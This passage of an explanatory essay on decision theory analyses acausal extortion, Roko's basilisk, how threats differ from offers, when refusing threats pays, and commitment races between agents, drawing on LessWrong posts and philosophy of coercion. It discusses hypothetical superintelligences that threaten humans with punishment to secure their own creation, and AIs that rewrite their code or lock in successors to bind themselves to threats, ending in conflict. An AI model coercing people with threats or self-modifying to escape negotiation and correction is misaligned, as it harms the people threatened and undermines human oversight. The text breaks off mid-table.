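The same reasoning applies to Alice's button. If Bob can't distinguish a real punisher from a bluffer, he is equally likely to comply with either. Alice therefore loses nothing by bluffing and saves $500 each time he refuses. Bob can work this out too, so he has no reason to expect the punishment.

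*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post, disputes this. It argues that the target only has to model the part of a superintelligence's mind that decides whether to punish, and that the reasoning behind that decision is short enough for a human to follow. According to the post, if the same reasoning determines both what the human expects and what the AI does, the AI can't think it through and then ignore it. If it could, the human would have been wrong to find the reasoning sound.

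That reply assumes, without showing it, that the human and the superintelligence decide by the same argument. Two calculators agree because both compute the same sum, but someone who guesses what a calculator will display isn't computing it. Similarly, a human who follows a short argument for punishing people has no good grounds for expecting a superintelligence to punish them unless the superintelligence decides by that argument. It might decide by a much longer one, which could include the option of bluffing.

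A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asks why the AI needs to be sure that the target can tell. If carrying out the punishment raised the chance of compliance even slightly, it might be worth the cost to an AI that cared enough about coming into existence. Let δ be the amount by which real punishment, compared with bluffing, raises the chance that a target complies, G what the AI gains from compliance, and C the average cost of punishing per target. Punishing pays if

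δ × G > C.

A tiny δ suffices if G is large enough. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI could reduce C by carrying out its threat in only a small, randomly chosen share of possible universes. But neither a larger G nor a smaller C helps if δ is zero, and Yudkowsky in effect claims that for humans it is zero, or so close that no superintelligence would bother with the threat. That is plausible, though nobody knows how to measure δ.

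Humans may therefore be safe because they know too little about distant extortioners, and a more capable agent would not share that ignorance. Another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. An AI that could model distant extortioners accurately would need a policy of refusing them, which a human can do without.

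### Extortioners with opposed demands

If Bob can imagine Alice, he can also imagine Carol, who wants the opposite and will harm him if he does what Alice wants. The table gives his average losses when complying with Alice costs him $1,000. It assumes that neither extortioner changes her plans in response to his policy.

| Alice punishes refusal | Carol punishes compliance | Cost of refusing Alice | Cost of complying with Alice |
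|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $1 million | no Carol | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% chance of losing $1 million | 1% chance of losing $1 million | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 2% chance of losing $1 million | 1% chance of losing $1 million | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| 1% chance of losing $3 million | 1% chance of losing $1 million | $30,000 | $11,000 |

When the two extortioners are equally likely and equally severe, their threats cancel and Bob saves $1,000 by ignoring both. In the last two rows, Carol's threat weakens Bob's reason to pay Alice but doesn't remove it. The threats cancel fully only if likelihood times severity is the same for both, as when Carol is half as likely as Alice but threatens twice the harm.

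Nobody knows these probabilities for distant superintelligences, but that doesn't mean they are equal. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that they are probably unequal. It contrasts the basilisk with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence threatens or promises something enormous. For any such claim, one can invent an equally credible opposite. An AI built on this planet within a few decades is a much more specific possibility, and it's easier to see why it would want people to help create it than why it would want them not to.

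But people create particular AI systems, not AI in general, and helping to create one may prevent the creation of another with different goals. The same post reports a similar argument from the LessWrong user Interstice, who says that so many possible AIs would be competing for influence over humans that nobody could make an informed decision to comply with any of them, and that each would have a reason to punish people for complying with its rivals. The post replies that AIs clever enough to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate. Perhaps so, but they might agree to leave humans alone rather than make a joint demand, and the post doesn't establish which is more likely.

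When the threatened harm is large, a tiny difference between the two probabilities can undo the cancellation. If the harm is equivalent to losing $1 trillion and complying costs $1,000, a difference of more than one in a billion makes complying look better. No human can estimate such probabilities that accurately. A target that complied whenever its estimates slightly favoured one extortioner would also reward whoever threatened the most. If the extortioners are responsive, this is a reason to adopt a policy of refusing instead of comparing them. But refusing unresponsive extortioners doesn't lower the chance of harm, so Bob still has to rely on the uncertain estimates.

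### Would distant agents rule out extortion?

In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that any civilization able to reason about one distant agent can reason about a great many, so he thinks it is a mistake to focus on a single distant extortioner. Instead of bargaining with each agent separately, the civilization would do better to work out which norms most of them would accept, a task he compares to moral philosophy.

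For this to work, civilizations that never communicate must be able to rely on each other's reasoning. If each simulates the other, it has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. Critch points to a result in logic called Payor's Lemma, which avoids the regress. Let x be the statement that everybody keeps some norm, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose the civilizations adopt rules that together guarantee

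□(□x → x) → x.

In words, they keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of everybody's keeping it would be borne out. It follows that they do keep it:

1. x → (□x → x). This holds whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By step 1, anyone with a proof of x can turn it into a proof of □x → x.
3. □x → x. This follows from step 2 and the rules they adopted.
4. □(□x → x). The first three steps are a proof of □x → x.
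5. x. This follows from step 4 and the rules they adopted.

The proof works for any x, so logic alone doesn't favor good norms over bad ones. However, the parties have to adopt the rules first. A civilization has a reason to adopt a norm that benefits it, but Bob has no such reason to adopt a rule that helps Alice extort him.

Critch expects the widely shared norms to include respect for boundaries, by which he means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing one. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, people's homes and the regions of space that different civilizations occupy. He suggests that civilizations could promote norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. He says that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive careful reasoning, but the claim that extortion would be rare is an inference from his view, which he never states outright.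 An extortioner harms others to get what it wants from them, so agents that insisted on consent would have reason to shun it or act against it.

Other writers make the inference more directly. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* says that *Project Lawful*, a work of fiction, predicts acausal coordination against deliberately bringing about whatever another agent values least. Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong, similarly argues that rational agents should oppose anyone who threatens others in this way, since they would not want to live in a reality where such threats were a common part of negotiation.

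Wei Dai doubts that anyone can know this much about distant agents. In his comment on Critch's post, he asks why civilizations would settle on norms instead of combining their goals and pursuing them jointly. Critch answers that combining goals makes a civilization vulnerable, for example to a partner that exaggerates its preferences, so civilizations would need boundaries first. Dai also points out that if most civilizations lose control of the AIs they build, those AIs may make up most of the agents involved, and it's even harder to say what they would agree to. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically.

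Even if the norms exist, they may not protect humans. Another commenter asks why distant civilizations would treat humans well when humans have so little to offer in return. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* compares this to how people leave animals out of their agreements because animals can't bargain. Critch's argument gives some reason to expect less extortion, but it doesn't show how much less or for whom, because nobody has evidence about how distant superintelligences behave.

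### Should someone who fears the basilisk comply?

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concludes that people should give in to acausal extortion if they have already thought about it so much that they can't be sure they have committed to refusing. It observes that LessWrong's users agree that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans but give different reasons, none of them decisive. It argues that the possible suffering is so extreme that even a 0.1% chance that the threat is real would be too high to ignore.

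The main problem with this conclusion is the idea that it can be too late to refuse. A CDT agent reasons that way once the letter has arrived, but a UDT agent can refuse without having committed itself earlier, because it asks which policy would have been best and follows it now. "Comply once you are frightened enough" is also a policy, and the one an extortioner would most like her targets to have. The post also treats the number of people who remain disturbed as a sign that the threat works, but an extortioner gets what she wants only if they comply. A commenter adds that the post considers how bad the outcome would be but gives too little attention to how likely it is.

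A LessWrong moderator takes the opposite side in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, arguing that people shouldn't worry because simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it would take something like a planet-sized brain. The moderator adds that people should stop thinking about acausal extortion if doing so is dangerous, and that worrying about it is a waste of time if it isn't. In the moderator's experience, explanations rarely satisfy badly frightened people, who tend to be caught in a loop of anxiety. Sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist may help them more. The moderator knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion.

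That advice doesn't settle the theoretical question, and one commenter objects that no current argument does. A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests making progress by writing out a program that maximizes expected utility and reasons its way into giving in to an acausal threat, then examining each step. Two things to check would be whether the program's belief that the extortioner's world exists in all its detail is justified, and whether events there should count enough to change what the program does here, given that there may be many such worlds.

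## Which threats should a policy of refusal cover?

A policy of refusal should cover threats that somebody makes because they expect the target to yield. It should not cover harm that would happen whatever the target's policy, such as damage from a boulder rolling down a hill. The distinction is hard to apply because a threat can have the same payoffs as an honest trade, and extortionists benefit from making their threats look like trades or accidents.

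### How threats differ from offers

Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will do something he dislikes if and only if he doesn't pay her. This could be extortion, but a shopkeeper who keeps the goods until a customer pays makes a proposal of the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that the words "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

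Extortion and trade can also have the same payoffs. If Bob pays the $1,000 that Alice demands, she ends up with $11,000 and he ends up with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses her button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If Alice instead started with $9,500 and Bob with nothing, and she proposed a joint project that would leave her with $11,000 and him with $9,000, Bob would be choosing between the same two outcomes. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes this point generally, treating extortion as equivalent in payoffs to bargaining over gains from trade.

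The two cases differ in what would have happened if Alice had proposed nothing. In the extortion case, she and Bob would both have kept $10,000. In the joint project, Bob would have had nothing, the same as if he turns her down. The *baseline* is what would have happened without the proposal. A *threat* is a proposal to leave the target worse off than the baseline unless it complies, and an *offer* is a proposal to leave it better off than the baseline if it does.

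*Coercive Offers*, a philosophy paper, examines a version of these definitions by Steiner. Let a be the value to the target of complying, b the value of refusing, and n the value of the baseline. Then the proposal is

- an offer if a > b = n,
- a threat if n > a > b,
- a "throffer", a mixture of the two, if a > n > b.

When Alice extorts Bob, n is $10,000, a is $9,000 and b is zero, so she is making a threat. In the joint project, a is $9,000 while b and n are both zero, so she is making an offer. The paper objects that some offers are worth refusing. If Alice offers Bob $1 for his car, for example, b is greater than a. Comparing only b and n avoids this problem, because refusing an offer leaves the target at the baseline, n, while refusing a threat leaves the target below it.

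But Bob chooses after Alice has made her proposal, when he can no longer have the baseline. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, asks why an outcome that can't happen should affect his decision. It observes that without a baseline, doing no harm would look the same as doing good, and not blowing up someone's car would be a charitable gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be the word people use when they sense that they shouldn't cooperate. If so, people who follow the advice not to give in to blackmail must still rely mostly on intuition to decide what counts as blackmail.

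### Choosing a baseline

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which shaped the modern debate, describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes two possible meanings of this phrase, a statistical baseline (what usually happens) and a moral baseline (what morality requires).

The statistical and moral baselines give different results in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the owner would otherwise beat him as usual, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because the owner should not be beating him at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the target prefers, here the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

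Michael Gorr goes further and would go by the target's preferences in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would like to get paid for doing nothing and customers would like free electricity. On Gorr's view, firing a worker who shirks, cutting off a customer who doesn't pay, or evicting a tenant who would prefer to live rent-free would be carrying out a coercive threat. Alan Wertheimer avoids this by asking whether the proposer would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, which often means violating its rights. On his account, bandits who demand grain are making a threat no matter how often they come.

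*Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's alternative, the subtraction baseline. Frankfurt objects that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than normal, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt would subtract the proposer's contribution and ask how the target would fare without it. Without the merchant, his customers would not have his goods at any price. Without the landlord, a tenant would not have the flat, so evicting her for unpaid rent leaves her no worse off than this baseline. Without the bandits, a farming family would keep all its grain.

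Blackmail is a difficult case for moral baselines. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes to the police unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, so the report would not leave the target worse off than morality requires. Some theorists therefore add that a proposal is illegitimate if it ties a legitimate act to an unrelated demand.

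A good moral baseline shows only who is acting wrongly, and a target choosing a policy also needs to know whether refusing would make the harm rarer. If the slave owner would continue the beatings whatever the slave did, refusing would deter nothing, and the slave would do better to comply if the task is less bad than a beating. If the owner began the beatings so that he could offer to withhold them in exchange for the task, a policy of refusal could remove his reason for them. The slave can't distinguish these cases from the proposal and the past beatings alone, because both are the same in each case.

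### Costs and purposes

One test that takes incentives into account counts a proposal as a threat only if carrying out the harm would leave the extortioner worse off than if she had never made the proposal. The extortioner in Mechanical Blackmail would lose $1,000,000 by publishing, so her letter is a threat. A stranger who offers Bob $500 to move his car loses nothing by keeping the money if he declines, so her offer isn't a threat.

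Eviction for unpaid rent usually isn't a threat on this test either. Suppose the rent is $1,000 a month, eviction costs the landlord $300, and another tenant is waiting. Over the next year, evicting the current tenant earns him $12,000 − $300 = $11,700, while letting her stay for free earns him nothing. He would evict her even if he had no hope of getting her to pay, so a UDT or FDT agent in her place pays the rent.

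If nobody else wants the flat, eviction costs the landlord $300 and gains him nothing, so it becomes a threat. The tenant still shouldn't conclude that she can live there for free, because a landlord who foresaw that she would stop paying would not have let her move in. Similarly, the driver in Parfit's story leaves behind anyone who won't pay once they reach the city. The tenant therefore has to compare paying for the flat with never getting it.

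Suppose bandits demand 50 of a farming family's 100 sacks of grain and will fight for all 100 if the family refuses. Their losses from fighting would be equivalent to 60 sacks, so they would end up 40 sacks better off than if they had stayed at home. Their demand is wrong, but it is not a threat by this test. Refusing would not send them away, so a family that can't defend itself should hand over the 50 sacks. If a wall raised the bandits' losses from fighting to 120 sacks, attacking would leave them 20 sacks worse off, and the same demand would be a threat. The bandits would then have a reason to pretend they would lose less by fighting, and the family would have to judge whether they were bluffing.

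The cost test gives odd results when the extortioner loses nothing by doing the harm, or enjoys it. Someone who can publish an embarrassing photograph with one click loses nothing by doing so. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* imagines someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. The commenter counts this as blackmail, even though the person would rather blow up the car.

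Another test is whether the extortioner would do the harm only to change the target's behavior. Suppose a road builder plans to knock down a house because it stands on the shortest route, but agrees to go around it if the owner pays for the detour. That isn't a threat, but it would be if the builder had chosen the route because the owner would pay to change it. On this test, the photograph is also a threat if the extortioner has no other reason to publish it. The person who enjoys explosions isn't making a threat, unless they developed that taste so that people would pay them not to cause explosions.

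To apply this test, the target can ask what the proposer would do if she thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. The commenter who suggests this gives the example of a bystander who demands $1,000 to save a drowning child. The demand is blackmail if the bystander would otherwise have saved the child for free, and a trade if the bystander would otherwise have walked past. One drawback, the commenter says, is that people could gain by making themselves crueler so that their threats looked like offers. Someone else objects that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not well defined, because it's unclear what such an agent would respond to instead.

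The table applies the tests to six cases.

| Case | Worse than what usually happens? | Worse than what morality requires? | Costs the proposer more than never proposing? | Only to change the target's behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blackmailer who would incriminate herself | yes | disputed | yes | yes |
| A landlord with another tenant waiting | no | no | no | no |
| Bandits who would profit from fighting | only if raids are rare | yes | no | no |
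| A stranger who withholds a reward | no | no | no | no |
| A bystander who would have saved the child for free | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A bystander who would have walked past | no | yes | no | no |

A test based on purpose alone would count too many acts as threats, so it also needs a baseline. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects a lopsided split costs both players money, and may do it only to get better offers. But the rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, which is what she would have had if the two had never played. She is no worse off than that baseline, so the responder hasn't threatened her.

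Punishment is harder to classify. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from retaliation, which is harm done in response to someone else's harmful or uncooperative act. It suggests that people accept retaliation because the practice benefits the average agent, whereas extortion harms them. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is its borderline case. The law technically extorts help from egoists who would otherwise do nothing, but most people are better off living under it. Prison is easier to justify to someone determined to ignore threats. Locking up a thief protects others even if the threat of prison never deterred him, so ignoring the threat doesn't remove society's reason to imprison him.

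A UDT or FDT agent can ask what its policy would encourage without first settling what the word "threat" means. One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* says that if he gives in to blackmailers, they will put more effort into digging up his secrets, whereas if he trades, traders will put more effort into getting goods he wants. Another says he wants the threatener to pick someone else and the trader to pick him. The general inequality, r × H < p × D, accounts for this effect through p and r, which are how often harmful proposals come to an agent that yields and to one that refuses, respectively. An agent that refuses rewards just drives away people who would have offered them, and this would apply to an AI offered a reward for sparing humans.

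### Should the target dodge a boulder?

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve. Rain and gravity loosened the boulder, and would have done so whatever her policy was. Swerving does her little harm and doesn't bring more boulders down the hill. The same is true of a charging animal that can't predict what she will do. In both cases r equals p, so refusing to move gains her nothing.

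Suppose a gang notices that a driver and others like her swerve to avoid falling boulders, so it starts rolling boulders down the hill to force them onto a private toll road. Once a boulder is moving, it will hit any car that stays in its path, just as a natural one would. But the gang rolled it because these drivers swerve. If drivers like her never swerved for the gang's boulders, the gang would have no reason to roll them. She should still dodge natural boulders, but a policy of refusal should cover the gang's, provided that not swerving would deter the gang well enough to be worth the risk.

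An extortioner can also turn herself into something like a boulder. She might destroy her ability to change her mind, rewrite her code to ignore the target's response, or send a messenger who has no authority to bargain. Harm then follows a refusal automatically, whatever the target says. But if she did this because she expected targets to yield to boulders, her decision was still a response to their expected behavior. The target should therefore ask whether the boulder would be there if agents like itself never yielded to such boulders.

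A target may find it hard to learn why an extortioner doesn't respond to refusal. An extortioner who wants to seem impossible to influence will hide how she became unresponsive. She may also have acted on what she expected of targets in general, in which case one target's refusal makes little difference unless many others decide the same way. Some extortioners may be unresponsive from the start, perhaps because they can't predict anyone or because they enjoy doing harm. A target that can't tell these extortioners from the rest needs one policy for all of them.

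### When some extortioners are unresponsive

Suppose there are 100 possible extortioners, each demanding $1,000. Ninety-five are responsive, meaning that they predict the target's policy perfectly and threaten it only if it would pay. The other five are unresponsive. They threaten the target whatever its policy is, and carry out the threat if it refuses. A target that pays everyone loses 100 × $1,000 = $100,000, while a target that refuses everyone is threatened only by the five unresponsive extortioners and loses 5 × H, where H is the harm each of them does.

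| Harm from each threat | Loss from paying everyone | Loss from refusing everyone | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | refuse |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | equal |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | pay |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $5,000,000 | pay |

If a share u of extortioners is unresponsive, refusing is the better policy when u < D/H, where D is the demand and H is the harm. This is the general inequality with r = u and p = 1. For example, when 5% of extortioners are unresponsive, yielding becomes the better policy once the harm is more than 20 times the demand.

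A refuser in this population knows that any threat it receives comes from one of the five. If the harm is $10,000, it loses $9,000 more by refusing the threat than by paying. Refusing all five costs it an extra $45,000 but saves it $95,000 in payments to the others.

The target would do better still if it could recognize the unresponsive extortioners and pay only them, which would cost 5 × $1,000 = $5,000. But then every responsive extortioner would have a reason to imitate them. If 20 of the 95 succeeded, the target would pay 25 extortioners a total of $25,000, which is still less than the $50,000 it would lose by refusing everyone. If 45 succeeded, it would pay $50,000 and do no better than if it had refused everyone. How much the target gains by paying unresponsive extortioners therefore depends on how well it can detect imitators.

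### Very large harms

The larger the harm is relative to the demand, the rarer unresponsive extortioners must be for refusal to be the better policy. They must make up less than 1% of the population if the harm is 100 times the demand, and less than one in a million if it is a million times the demand.

A target would struggle to establish that unresponsive extortioners are so rare. If it checks n possible extortioners chosen at random and finds them all responsive, it can be 95% confident that the unresponsive share is below about 3/n. It would therefore have to check about 60 extortioners for a harm 20 times the demand, and about three million for a harm a million times the demand. For larger harms, the target has to rely on theoretical arguments that unresponsive extortioners are rare, and those arguments must be extremely reliable.

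According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well when the extortioner has much more to gain than to lose, the target could lose much more by refusing than it could gain, and the threat would hurt the target much more than the extortioner, as Alice's button does.

A huge threat isn't automatically a reason to yield, though. A refuser's losses depend on the harm that unresponsive extortioners do, because responsive ones never threaten a refuser. Suppose the 95 responsive extortioners would each threaten $1,000,000 of harm, while the five unresponsive ones threaten $10,000 each. Refusing everyone still costs $50,000 and paying everyone still costs $100,000, so the responsive extortioners gain nothing by making their threats bigger.

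The result changes if even one unresponsive extortioner makes a million-dollar threat. Refusing everyone then costs 4 × $10,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,040,000. If the target yields only to million-dollar threats, all 95 responsive extortioners will make threats of that size. The target would then pay 96 extortioners a total of $96,000 and lose $40,000 when the other four carry out their threats. The total of $136,000 is more than paying everyone would cost. One extortioner who can't be deterred and can do enough harm therefore makes it worth paying everyone, including the 95 whom refusal would have deterred.

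Responsive extortioners therefore benefit when others are unresponsive. If 100 extortioners each demand $1,000 and threaten $10,000 of harm, and five of them are unresponsive, targets refuse and the other 95 get nothing. If six of those 95 also became unresponsive, refusing everyone would cost a target $110,000, while paying everyone would cost $100,000. Targets who noticed the change would pay, and every extortioner would collect $1,000. But if targets kept refusing, those six would lose money carrying out their threats.

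## What if the extortioner commits to ignoring the refusal?

A policy of refusal doesn't deter an extortioner who commits to her threat regardless of the target's policy. The argument that targets gain by ignoring threats also implies that extortioners gain by ignoring refusals. If both follow it, she carries out the threat and both lose, and neither UDT nor FDT settles which of them should have given way.

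### A game with two equilibria

Suppose an extortioner demands 5 from a target and can commit to a threat. The target's policy is either to yield or to refuse. If the target refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses 10 and the target loses 100. The table lists her payoff first.

| | Target's policy is to yield | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
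| She binds herself to a threat | 5, −5 | −10, −100 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. "Threat, yield" is an equilibrium because the extortioner would give up 5 if it dropped the threat, and the target would lose 100 instead of 5 if it refused. "No threat, refuse" is also an equilibrium, because the extortioner would lose 10 if it made a threat, and the target already has its best possible result.

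Game theorists often set aside "no threat, refuse" because it relies on the target refusing even though that would hurt it if a threat came. But targets and extortioners that use UDT or FDT both stick to their policies even at a loss, so this ability doesn't favor either side.

What each should do depends on what it expects of the other. If the extortioner thinks the target will yield with probability y, binding herself to the threat is worth

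y × 5 − (1 − y) × 10

to her. This is positive if y is more than two-thirds, so she commits if she thinks yielding is more than two-thirds likely.

In the general rule r/p < D/H, the target has D = 5 and H = 100, so it should refuse only if refusing makes a threat less than one-twentieth as likely as yielding does. An extortioner who predicts the target well and acts on her prediction meets that condition. If her choice to threaten doesn't depend on whether the target would refuse, the target loses 20 times as much by refusing as by yielding.

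### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *The Blackmail Equation* examines whose decision depends on whose, based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A baron has had an affair with a countess and considers demanding money to keep it secret, although exposure would ruin him too. The table gives his payoff first.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
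| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron chooses a tactic, which fixes what he will do if the countess pays and if she doesn't. When he considers a tactic, he assumes she will know he has adopted it and will respond as well as she can.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best response | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
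| Blackmail | silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |
| Not a word | silent | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | do not pay | −100, −100 |

Blackmail gives him the most, so he chooses it and she pays. He expects never to carry out the threat, so he doesn't mind how much it would hurt him. Armstrong points out that the baron could add burning down his own palace to the threat without making it less attractive to himself. This works only because he is certain of her response. If he had doubts, he would blackmail her only if he were more than 100/110, or about 91%, sure she would pay.

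The countess loses because she treats the baron's tactic as fixed, while he chooses it by working out how she will respond. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the agent choosing boxes. Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other, since each would have to treat the other's decision as fixed.

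If the baron treated the countess's policy as fixed, she would have the advantage. She would lose 10 under a policy of paying and nothing under a policy of refusing, so she would refuse. Armstrong adds that if her brother, an archduke, had the advantage over the baron, he could protect her by threatening to shoot the baron for blackmailing her. The baron would then give up the idea. In this model, whoever has the advantage wins, but the model doesn't explain how anyone gets it.

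Readers of the post disagreed about that. One asked why the countess could not have committed to never responding to blackmail. Another answered, "Who precommits first wins." On this view, once the baron has bound himself, a later commitment by the countess doesn't help her because he will reveal the affair anyway.

A third reader denied that commitments have an order. An agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, so announcing a commitment only reveals what was already true. The baron can read in the countess's code that she would refuse, so he doesn't threaten her. But the baron's own code might determine that he threatens her whatever her code contains. In that case, they would both lose 100, and reading each other's code would only let them foresee it.

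### Commitment races

A *commitment race* is a contest in which each agent gains by binding itself before taking the other's decision into account. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how such races arise among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's malice created their options. He calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

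"First" means before learning of the other agent's commitment, not earlier in clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore lose the race by working out what the other will do before deciding what to do itself. This makes the problem worse for distant agents that only model each other. Kokotajlo thinks that they can't bluff, because others are effectively watching them think, and that they feel constant pressure to commit before thinking any further.

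Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can bind themselves to a disastrous conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

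These standards can differ widely. Suppose a joint project can give each AI up to 100 points. The second AI can get all 100 as long as the first takes no more than 50, but each point the first takes above 50 reduces the second's share by two. The Nash solution gives the first AI 50 and the second 100, because this maximizes the product of their shares (50 × 100 = 5,000). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If each AI has committed to the standard that favors it, the first demands 67 and the second demands 100, and each sees the other as demanding more than its fair share.

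Kokotajlo argues that a clever agent won't necessarily avoid this by foreseeing it and making a better commitment. Agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing earlier, when it knows less. He also argues that threats and costly fights may not be as rare among AIs as they seem to be among humans, because an AI could bind itself far more firmly by altering its code and might be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

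Conditional commitments may not prevent the race either. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead have promised to drop its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible. But DiGiovanni points out that an AI might expect the other to exploit such a promise by demanding more, and so commit unconditionally.

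### Two updateless agents playing Chicken

A UDT agent doesn't need to rush to bind itself, because it can always do what it would have wanted to commit to. This prevents some blunders. For example, an agent that commits rashly because it overlooked a fair compromise can still adopt the compromise later if its earlier self would have approved. But DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updatelessness doesn't remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demands. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken.

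In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. The extortion game is a lopsided version in which the extortioner drives straight by binding herself to the threat, and the target does so by adopting a policy of refusal.

Suppose the extortioner is 80% sure that the target will yield. The threat is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, so she commits. The target believes that extortioners threaten everyone who yields but only 3% of those who refuse. It would lose 5 by yielding and an average of 3 by refusing, so it refuses. Both have chosen the policy that looks best given their beliefs, but she loses 10 and the target loses 100.

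In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto reaches a similar conclusion by considering what agents gain and lose by learning. He observes that an agent whose decision depends on its opponent's can always avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit that dependence. An agent that ignores its opponent's decision avoids exploitation but risks a crash. Even thinking about what the opponent will probably do is a form of learning, so an agent worried about exploitation might commit almost immediately, while its beliefs about its opponent are still crude.

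Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent can still learn anything safely, because it reacts to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the hard part is choosing which decisions should depend on which information. The agent has to make that choice using its initial beliefs, and agents that start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

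Another commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but always act on what they work out by reasoning. Thinking clearly would then never put an agent at a disadvantage, and commitment races would end reasonably. Soto mainly worries that other agents might not follow this rule. An agent that always acts on its reasoning will work out that a committed extortioner won't back down, and then yield to her.

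DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. Many of these arguments rely on solutions to the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a way to guarantee that they both cooperate. But bargainers may each prefer a different agreement, and being better at making binding commitments doesn't help them choose one.

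Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of oneself. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not the copy, which improves equally. Similarly, greater intelligence makes an agent better both at coordinating and at getting slightly more than its share. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

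### Yielding some of the time

If always refusing risks a disaster and always yielding invites threats, a target could yield some of the time. Yudkowsky presents such a rule for the ultimatum game in *Project Lawful*, and Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong user, has extended it to threats.

Suppose the players have $10 to split and the responder considers $5 each fair. If the proposer offers $4 and would keep $6, the responder accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so the proposer gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average. In general, the responder accepts an unfair offer of x dollars with a probability just below 5/(10 − x).

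| Offer | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always accepts) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 63% | just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 |

The proposer can't do better than offering $5, just as if the responder rejected every unfair offer. But if she offers less anyway, perhaps because she has a different idea of fairness, they still usually reach a deal. If the responder rejected everything below $5, they would both get nothing.

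The same method works for threats. Let G be what the extortioner gains if the target yields and C what it costs her to carry out the threat. If the target yields with probability y, threatening is worth y × G − (1 − y) × C to her. She loses on average if

y < C/(G + C).

The target can yield with any probability below this limit without making threats profitable. In the game with two equilibria, the limit is 10/(5 + 10), or two-thirds. The table applies the rule to the earlier cases, assuming the extortioner has made a threat and will carry it out if the target refuses.

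| Case | Limit on the chance of yielding | Loss from always yielding | Average loss just below the limit | Loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
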